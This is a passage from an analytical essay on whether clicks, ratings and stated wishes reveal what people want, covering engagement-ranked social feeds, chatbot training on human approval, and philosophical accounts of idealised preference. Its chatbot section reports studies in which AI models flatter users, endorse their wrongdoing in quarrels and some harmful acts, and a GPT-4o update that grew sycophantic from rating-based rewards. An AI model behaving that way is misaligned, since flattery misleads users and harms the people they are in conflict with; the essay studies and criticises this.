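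Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 3 × 0.02, or 0.26. She would never like a post by a politician she can't stand, but she has a 20% chance of leaving an angry comment, so his post scores 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. If the other terms are equal, she sees the politician's post first.

This treats her reply as a revealed preference for seeing the post. But the post was already on her screen when she replied, and she hadn't been given the option of not seeing it. At most, her reply shows that once she had seen the post, she preferred answering it to scrolling past.

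Following an account is closer to a choice about what to see than clicking is, but on some platforms it has little influence on the feed. According to *The Missing Link*, friends and followed accounts supply only 7% of the content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook.

### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

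In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets in each user's personalised feed. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all of these tweets in random order, without seeing them in their feed first. The chronological list served as a baseline because it reflects whom people follow but not what the algorithm predicts they will react to.

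Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological list. Reading the algorithm's selection made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

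The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating some twenty tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling. The algorithm also influences the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

### Ranking tweets by what users say

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so she rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

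Ranking by users' answers also brought the feed closer to an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from their own side. Tweets from users' political opponents made up 16% of political tweets in the algorithm's original feed, compared with 11% in the chronological list. The new ranking removed many of the opponents' tweets, which accounts for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

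There may have been few civil tweets from opponents among the twenty available, half of which were picked for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostility and avoided the shift towards the reader's own side. The result was no worse by users' own ratings, because it only changed the order of tweets they had scored equally.

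Still, the simulation shows that a feed can match what its users say they want and be worse for the people they disagree with. If Ruth says she wants to read attacks on the other party, her answer may be good evidence of what she wants, but whether a platform should supply the attacks depends partly on how they affect other people.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values in general. The participants completed a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, including humility and hedonism. The researchers then assessed which of these values each post in the participants' feeds expressed.

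Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express the values those people said they held. But Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that the feed algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

Replies seem to be the main reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were where Epstein saw a meaningful mismatch between people's values and the posts they reacted to. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein said he didn't know why, but X might simply carry more right-wing content.

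The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying caused people to see more of what they disliked, but a comment from inside the company supports that explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said X had since given a large boost to predicted replies when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the data from autumn 2024 no longer describe the feed, but the drop in ragebait is further evidence that replies had been driving it.

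Ruth may want to read a post even if it conflicts with her values. If she values tolerance, for example, she may want to know what intolerant politicians are planning. Epstein speculated that many people do want to hear from the other side, and conceded that his 19 values might not capture this wish. Milli and colleagues avoid the problem by asking users directly about each tweet. Users gave lower ratings to the political tweets the algorithm chose, which makes it less likely that they were glad to keep track of their opponents.

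### Three feeds during an election

Neither of these studies changed what anyone saw from day to day. An experiment published in *Nature* did: *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by William Brady and colleagues. They used Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they assigned 2,000 American users at random to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

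- an engagement feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified" feed, which gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to toxic posts, and more to constructive ones

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

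Even so, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company that tracked only those actions could have missed a difference that its users noticed.

That comparison needs some caution because the researchers required participants to use the site. Under the original plan, they had to log in at least twice a day and post, like or share something at least once. A referee of Brady's plan worried that people would log in, like the first post they saw and leave. The requirement also makes it hard to tell who would have stopped using a feed they disliked. Bluesky's users also lean left. The diversified feed changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the extra enjoyment.

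The result still counts against a common defence of engagement ranking, which is that people click on angry posts because they enjoy them.

### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Someone who keeps scrolling through posts she doesn't value is like a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether the host should refill the bowl. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or hopes someone will move them out of reach.

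They model a user as two systems that share control. The reflective system values posts and would like to stop after a while. The impulsive system reacts only to the post in front of it. Three quantities do most of the work:

- $v$ is the average value of a post to the reflective system, compared with a value of 1 for spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each post, that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.
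- $p$ is the chance that a post triggers the impulsive system, which moves straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop.

The reflective system wants $1/(1-q)$ posts on average. When it has had enough, there is a chance $p$ of one more post, $p^2$ of two, and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$ unwanted posts. If visiting is worthwhile at all, the average session and its net value are therefore

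$$\text{posts seen}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net value}=\frac{v}{1-q}-\text{posts seen}.$$

Suppose a post that Ruth still wants is worth 2 to her, twice as much as other uses of her time. She wants ten posts ($q=0.9$) and the impulsive system takes over 80% of the time. She sees 14 posts on average, which leaves her 2 × 10 − 14 = 6 better off than if she had stayed away. The platform now considers some changes:

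| Version of the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts seen | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0.80 | 19 | 11 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

Two of the changes lengthen her sessions from 14 posts to 19. One nearly doubles the value she gets from the feed and the other removes most of it, but a platform that measured only session length would rate them equally. The last version would make her sessions even longer if she used it, but her reflective system anticipates this, so she deletes the app instead. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who publicly quit a platform are often its heaviest users, which is puzzling if heavy use means that they like it.

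The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues think some engaging content is good for users, and that a platform with this aim can keep offering more of it.

The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are Ruth's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and data on her scrolling can't confirm it. It is also open to Infante and colleagues' objection to looking for a rational agent inside every person. For example, Ruth may watch silly videos on impulse after a long shift, feel better, and disapprove of herself out of snobbery.

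*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when a user like Ruth can train her feed by ignoring what tempts her. Suppose a tempting clip holds her for 20 minutes once she opens it and a useful one for 5. An algorithm that maximises her viewing time will keep offering tempting clips unless she opens fewer than a quarter of them. Until the algorithm adapts, she gives up whatever small pleasure those clips offered, so ignoring them is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that even a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to reject a clip, can greatly reduce how far ahead she has to plan.

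### A platform its users would pay to be rid of

In this model, Ruth can leave whenever her reflective system decides the platform isn't worth it. Leaving may be harder if all her friends are there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would ordinarily read such figures as the benefit users get from a product.

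The students also considered deactivating the accounts of everyone at their university, including their own. They were willing to *pay* an average of $28 to have this done for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

The two sets of answers are consistent. Treat the TikTok averages as if they belonged to one student, and set the value of a month in which nobody uses it at zero:

| What happens | Value to her |
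|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 |

The user opens the app every day because, while everyone else is on TikTok, being on it is worth −$28 to her and being off it is worth −$87. Much of that $59 difference may be the harm of being left out, which TikTok's popularity creates. Her use is evidence that she prefers being on TikTok to being off it *given that everyone else is on it*. It doesn't show whether she would prefer a world without TikTok, because she can't bring that about on her own.

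A student might have offered to pay because she thought TikTok was bad for her classmates, in which case her answer was partly a moral judgement, like a smoker's support for a cigarette tax. The averages also don't show which students would miss the app, and students may find four weeks without it more appealing than a lifetime. These doubts affect how much students would gain if they all left together, but we still can't infer from a student's use of TikTok that she wants it to exist.

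### Are the answers just flattering?

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that survey answers may reflect how people want to look. Nearly everyone would like to be the sort of person who reads careful reporting about both parties, and saying so takes little effort. Clicking takes time, and people do it when they think nobody is judging them, so perhaps their clicks show what they really want.

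*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To limit self-flattering answers, Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. Participants prioritized accuracy and diversity, and found their feeds more satisfying than one built for engagement. But choosing for someone else can also distort answers, as it may have done with Boris and the experience machine, because it's easy to choose serious news for someone who won't be bored by it. Kim and colleagues also excluded the four people who showed no gap, since they wanted to understand the gap, not measure how common it is.

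The Twitter audit offers a better test of the flattery theory. If users were mainly trying to look open-minded, they should have asked for more tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on them. Instead, they asked for fewer tweets from their opponents, and the attacks on those opponents remained. They don't seem to have been trying to look especially noble.

Some causes of clicks make them poor evidence of what people value. Suppose that Ruth replies to 10% of the political posts she is glad to have seen and 10% of those she wishes she hadn't. Her reply to a post is then no evidence of which kind it was. If she likes 20% of the first kind and 2% of the second, her liking a post makes the odds that she was glad to see it ten times higher. These figures are invented, but Epstein's finding about replies suggests a similar difference. A platform could survey a small sample of users to find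 out which reactions go with posts that people value, and weight each reaction accordingly.

A user's clicks and answers can differ without either being false. Ruth can want to read an infuriating post and want not to want it, as she does with cigarettes. Brown argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires like this because behaviour alone reveals so little about them.

### Looking for better evidence

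A platform could start by measuring regret, interrupting a random sample of users at the end of a session to ask whether the time was well spent. In the worked example, Ruth should be happier with the 19 posts that stayed interesting than with the 19 that were hard to put down, so her answers would show a difference between the two feeds that her behaviour could not. People may also express regret partly to make a good impression, so it would help to find out whether they act on it.

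People who say they want to use social media less can act on that wish with a commitment device, which restricts what they can do later. If someone's clicks showed everything she wanted, she would have no reason to block her own access to an app at ten o'clock. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use. Using a model of habit and self-control, it estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact share depends on the model, but people who said they wanted to cut back only to feel better about themselves would have had little reason to set limits that got in their way. Refusing a limit is harder to interpret, because the person may be content with her use or may wrongly expect to stop in time.

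Platforms can also let people choose how their feeds work. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users sliders for Schwartz's 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. The average correlation between the new order and the engagement ranking was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The two rankings therefore put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. Users recognised the effect of their settings more often than expected by chance, but less reliably when they set several values at once.

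The main question is whether people keep such settings after the novelty wears off. Twitter already let users switch to a chronological feed, but those who stayed with the algorithm may have liked it or may never have opened the menu. Goldin and Reck's approach to pensions would help tell these apart. A platform could start half of its new users on a feed ranked by engagement and half on one ranked by their stated values, let everyone try both, and count how many switch in each direction. If people switched to the values feed and stayed there even when they were bored and no researcher was asking, it would be hard to argue that they had stated those values only to look good.

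None of these tests would detect a collective trap, because each gives Ruth a choice only about her own account. She might turn down a limit on her own phone and still vote for one that also applied to all her friends.

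## Chatbot ratings and the consequences of approval

Companies that run chatbots can ask people whether an answer was good, which social networks rarely do. A rating seems to be better evidence than a click in one respect, since few people rate something highly because it enraged them. But people do give high ratings to answers that tell them they are right, and developers use these ratings to train chatbots.

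### How ratings become a goal

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score answers by how likely people are to pick them. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

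*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to the economic theory of revealed preference. If raters pick a reassuring answer over a blunt one 60% of the time, the random utility model assigns the reassuring answer a utility that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

Training can turn this small lead into something close to a rule. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from the model it started as. With the standard penalty, the best-scoring chatbot gives the two answers in the ratio

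$$\frac{P(\text{reassuring})}{P(\text{blunt})}=\text{starting ratio}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the lead and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot starts by giving both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up giving the reassuring one 98% of the time. The raters were split 60 to 40, yet users almost never see the blunt answer.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer, or how strongly. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, an early model, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but then combined everything into one score. Raters who can't check a legal argument or a medical explanation may go by how fluent and confident it sounds. The reward model learns to predict raters' approval, whatever the reason for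 it, and the chatbot is then trained to maximize that predicted approval.

### Flattery in eleven models

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind that is hard to catch by checking facts. Suppose Ruth broke a promise not to smoke in her sister's kitchen, and the two quarrelled. Ruth tells a chatbot she thinks she did something wrong, and it flatters her by disagreeing, saying she did what was right for her.

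Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for everyday advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature

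They checked another language model's judgements against people's, then used it to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For everyday advice, the humans' rate was 39% and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the human rate was zero by design, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49 and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

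The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of the full set. That is still a lot for statements about acts such as lying and forging signatures.

### What a flattering answer does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. One of these two also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other whether participants believed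 a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattering replies, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
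| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In their messages, 75% of the people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. A warm tone made no difference to these results. Thinking that an AI had written the reply made people trust it less, but it didn't change these results either. Labelling a reply "written by AI" would therefore probably not stop flattery from prolonging Ruth's quarrel.

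People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI that gave them 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the third experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. No participant compared the two kinds of reply side by side, as raters do when a chatbot is trained, though judging by the ratings they would probably have preferred the approving one.

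Cheng and colleagues suggest that the higher ratings arise because people value thinking well of themselves and seek out whatever helps them do so. Philosophers have offered similar debunking explanations for why people refuse the experience machine. If Ruth would enjoy hearing that she was right even when she was wrong, her high rating is poor evidence that the advice served her, and no evidence that it served her sister, who did not rate it.

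### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the company had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

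The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment didn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' approval, and later said this was the wrong decision.

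OpenAI based its judgment that the launch was a mistake on more than what users liked, since its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account that followed, it promised to let its testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics looked good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

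Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and used the results in training two of its 2026 models. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships, which Ruth would be asking about, and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used harder cases and a different definition, and Anthropic was assessing its own chatbot.

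### When choices beat instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people's choices did slightly better than their written instructions, which a developer might turn to if approval is a poor guide.

Ellis and Huang asked 267 American participants to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Their bonuses depended partly on what the agent picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions, and had both predict the new choices.

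| What the AI knew about the person | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did, if the choices weren't too easy. The advantage of choices was small, less than half a question out of 13. Choices predicted better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

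A written description can convey a person's preferences, but people seem to struggle to write one. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from her first 13 choices, a copy of Claude that saw only this description got 73% right.

People whose choices broke the standard theory of risk had the most trouble. Suppose Ruth prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under the theory she should have chosen the $30 again. Each additional reversal like this was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of the instructions, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of the choices. People were also bad at telling which method suited them. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference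 picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

### Why both results can be right

Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person later chose. This measures how accurately a method predicts a preference, not whether satisfying the preference would be good for the person. Cheng and colleagues found a preference that is easy to predict but harmful to satisfy. A chatbot trained with a reward model that predicted Ruth's ratings perfectly would give her the answer about her sister that she would rate highest, so more accurate predictions would make the flattery worse.

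Lotteries also lack the features that make ratings of personal advice misleading. Participants saw every prize and its probability before choosing, whereas Ruth rates the advice before she knows how her sister will react. A choice between lotteries affects nobody else and isn't evidence of whether the chooser is a good person. Ellis and Huang leave to future work the cases where stated and revealed preferences are likely to differ, such as those involving present bias or the wish to look good.

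Even with lotteries, an agent that learns from Ruth's choices will copy her reversals. No record of her behaviour can show whether those reversals are mistakes to correct or tastes to respect, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued.

An experiment could combine the two results. People would write instructions for how a chatbot should advise them about their conflicts, then rate flattering and frank replies about a real conflict of theirs. Some would presumably write "tell me when I'm wrong" and then give a lower rating to the reply that told them they were wrong. A month later, they and the other people in the conflict could judge which reply had been better.

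An AI that has both kinds of evidence must follow one or the other when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that, in such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. They link the difference to how the two companies train their models. So Ruth's instruction to be frank may carry more weight with one company's product than with the other's, and she is unlikely to know this.

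### What people mean by truthfulness

If approval is replaced as the target, someone has to choose the replacement. The public is the obvious group to ask. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked in a survey to instruct an AI how to behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% of respondents asked for it, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and people who didn't mention truthfulness may still object to a chatbot misleading them. The respondents were also English-speaking online workers.

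Among the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the chatbot to include unpopular views. If three such people ask whether vaping helps smokers quit, the first wants links to trials, the second wants to know what doctors recommend, and the third wants to hear from doctors who disagree. An answer that one of them considers truthful may seem evasive or biased to another.

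Respondents disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human and how strictly it should refuse requests. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction that choosing between two chatbot replies can't express. Sorting the respondents' answers required judgement, and the two people who did it agreed only moderately.

### Asking again after the consequences

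One proposal still relies on users' ratings but changes when users give them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's advice when they get it and again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

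The study is tiny, and most of the conversations were about homework. Of the five ratings, only trust changed by more than chance would readily explain, and only barely. Asking people to reconsider may also have made them more critical, regardless of what had happened since their first ratings.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want companies to go further and offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could overrule its advice. The developer would check days or weeks later for signs such as less regret or more progress towards a goal. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every few days whether a man who rarely answers her messages is just busy. Each reassuring reply may be reasonable, but a month of them could keep her from facing the truth, and ratings at the end of each conversation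 would not show that effect.

Such feedback is slow, sparse and private, and it is hard to tell which of a hundred replies led to a good or bad outcome. Anderson and colleagues suggest stand-ins that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider the other person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these stand-ins predict outcomes that matter.

Under this proposal Ruth decides later, after the chatbot has already influenced her. If it persuaded her that the quarrel was her sister's fault, she may still be grateful for the advice a month later, without ever finding out how an apology would have gone. Her sister still has no say, although Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others. Somebody must also choose whether to measure regret or progress, and whether to wait a week or a year. People who disagree about what makes an answer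 truthful may still disagree once they know how things turned out. If Ruth tries vaping and still smokes, the three people who asked about it could each say the answer they wanted was the truthful one.

### Training for aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject typical preferences as the target for AI alignment. They would train every AI to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and respectful of the law. Once it met these requirements, it could adapt to people's languages, customs and values. They describe the requirements as what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to deal with, one that is accurate instead of flattering.

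Kazeev and Phan would judge competence by results. A business plan is good if the business survives, and advice about a quarrel is good if the relationship recovers. But a system trained only on results would learn to lie whenever lying worked, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan therefore require honesty even when a lie would produce a better result. They think this requirement should rule out both flattery, which deceives people to win approval, and paternalism, which deceives them for their own good.

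The proposal is strongest where a fact can be checked. If users believe that most of the world's children are unvaccinated, the chatbot should correct them even if they rate the correction poorly. The proposal is weaker for Ruth's quarrel, because "you did what was right for you" makes no factual claim that a benchmark could score as wrong. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which result counts. If Ruth wants to make peace, flattery is bad advice, but if she wants to feel vindicated, it is less clear why the floor would rule flattery out.

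Kazeev and Phan's appeal to aspirations suggests that people decide, on reflection. The survey gives this some support, since truthfulness was the most common request. But Kazeev and Phan would keep accuracy in the floor even if people did not aspire to it, because they defend it by its results for societies. They would measure it with forecasting scores and calibration tests, which check whether claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. These measures suit the person who wants to know what the trials found, but they don't settle how much space to give a doctor who holds a minority view. Someone has to decide that for the person who asked for unpopular views, and at present it would be the developer.

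### Agreeing on the assistant's job

Tan and colleagues would start from the assistant's role. People don't expect a good doctor or teacher to do whatever pleases them, because both jobs come with standards. A general-purpose assistant should have standards too, and Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in them to negotiate and agree on them. The standards could vary between systems, since a tutor and a companion do different jobs.

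This would change the question raters answer. Ruth would say which reply a good adviser should give someone in her position, rather than which one she prefers. She might well choose the frank reply while wishing she had received the other. Her sister would also count, because people have a stake in how chatbots advise users who are quarrelling with them.

Role norms also accommodate the survey responses better because they can include conditions, such as "give the mainstream medical view by default, and the dissenting view if someone asks for it". All three people who asked about vaping might accept that rule, although none of them would have written it.

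People negotiating a standard might also all agree to "be truthful" and discover later that they meant different things by it. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week when OpenAI withdrew its update, so nearly everyone has some stake in the result, and someone must choose who negotiates and what happens if they can't agree. Kazeev and Phan add that people with bad values could negotiate a bad standard, and that a fair procedure would then lend it authority, so they would make their floor non-negotiable. But the people on the losing side of that decision would want to know why the floor contains what it does. If the answer is that most people would want it if they thought about it, someone would have to test that claim by getting people to think about it.

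## What a person would want with full information

Developers rely on a hypothetical preference when they defend a chatbot's standards by saying that people would want them on reflection. Many philosophers give such preferences a more basic role, holding that what is good for a person is whatever she would want with full information and clear reasoning. They call this her idealised preference, and Harsanyi held the same view of what he called true preferences.

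Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why people's existing preferences are an unreliable guide to what would benefit them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Marrying him would not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although she would love it and benefit from having it.

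Someone could accept both examples and still treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person, as Hausman and McPherson do. Subjectivists about well-being instead hold that pineapple is good for the second woman *because* she would want it if she knew what it was like.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a person's desire is rational. She repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they bear on what she wants. Nobody praises her, shames her or argues with her, so only the facts can change her mind. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it would survive this process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy.

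Suppose Ruth grew up poor and can't bring herself to buy a winter coat that she can easily afford. Each time she hesitates in the shop, she pictures her bank balance and the walk to work in January. Brandt thought that repeatedly picturing the facts like this would tend to weaken desires exaggerated by early hardship. Her craving for cigarettes might survive, because it comes from nicotine and not from ignorance. She could picture the damage to her lungs every day for a year and still want the next cigarette. If so, the craving would pass the test, but so would her wish to see her son grow up, which might well outweigh it.

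Picturing facts vividly can also destroy a harmless desire. If Ruth pictured her friends' digestive tracts at every meal, she might stop wanting to eat with them, but it would be odd to conclude that those dinners had never been good for her. Brandt can't easily dismiss such facts as irrelevant, because he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wanted.

### Railton's adviser

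In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what an informed version of someone would advise. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that they are good for Lonnie, whatever he craves.

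In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton asks what the adviser "would want his nonidealized self A to want", not what the adviser wants for himself. The difference matters because the adviser and A have different needs. If Ruth knew everything, she would not need a map, but she would want the actual Ruth, who gets lost, to carry one.

Railton calls what passes this test a person's "objective interests". They are objective because they depend on ordinary facts, such as how Lonnie digests milk, so Lonnie can be wrong about them. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals, but the analysis does explain Lonnie's mistake without appealing to anything mysterious.

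It also gives measured preferences a role. Suppose the shop has run out of milk and Lonnie buys a clear soda. He feels better, and after a few such trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he travels. His wants have moved towards his interests because he got quick feedback from his own body. Researchers could treat an experienced traveller's choice of drink as good evidence of what he needs. Beshears and colleagues gave more weight to workers' later pension choices for a similar reason.

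### Too many lives to know

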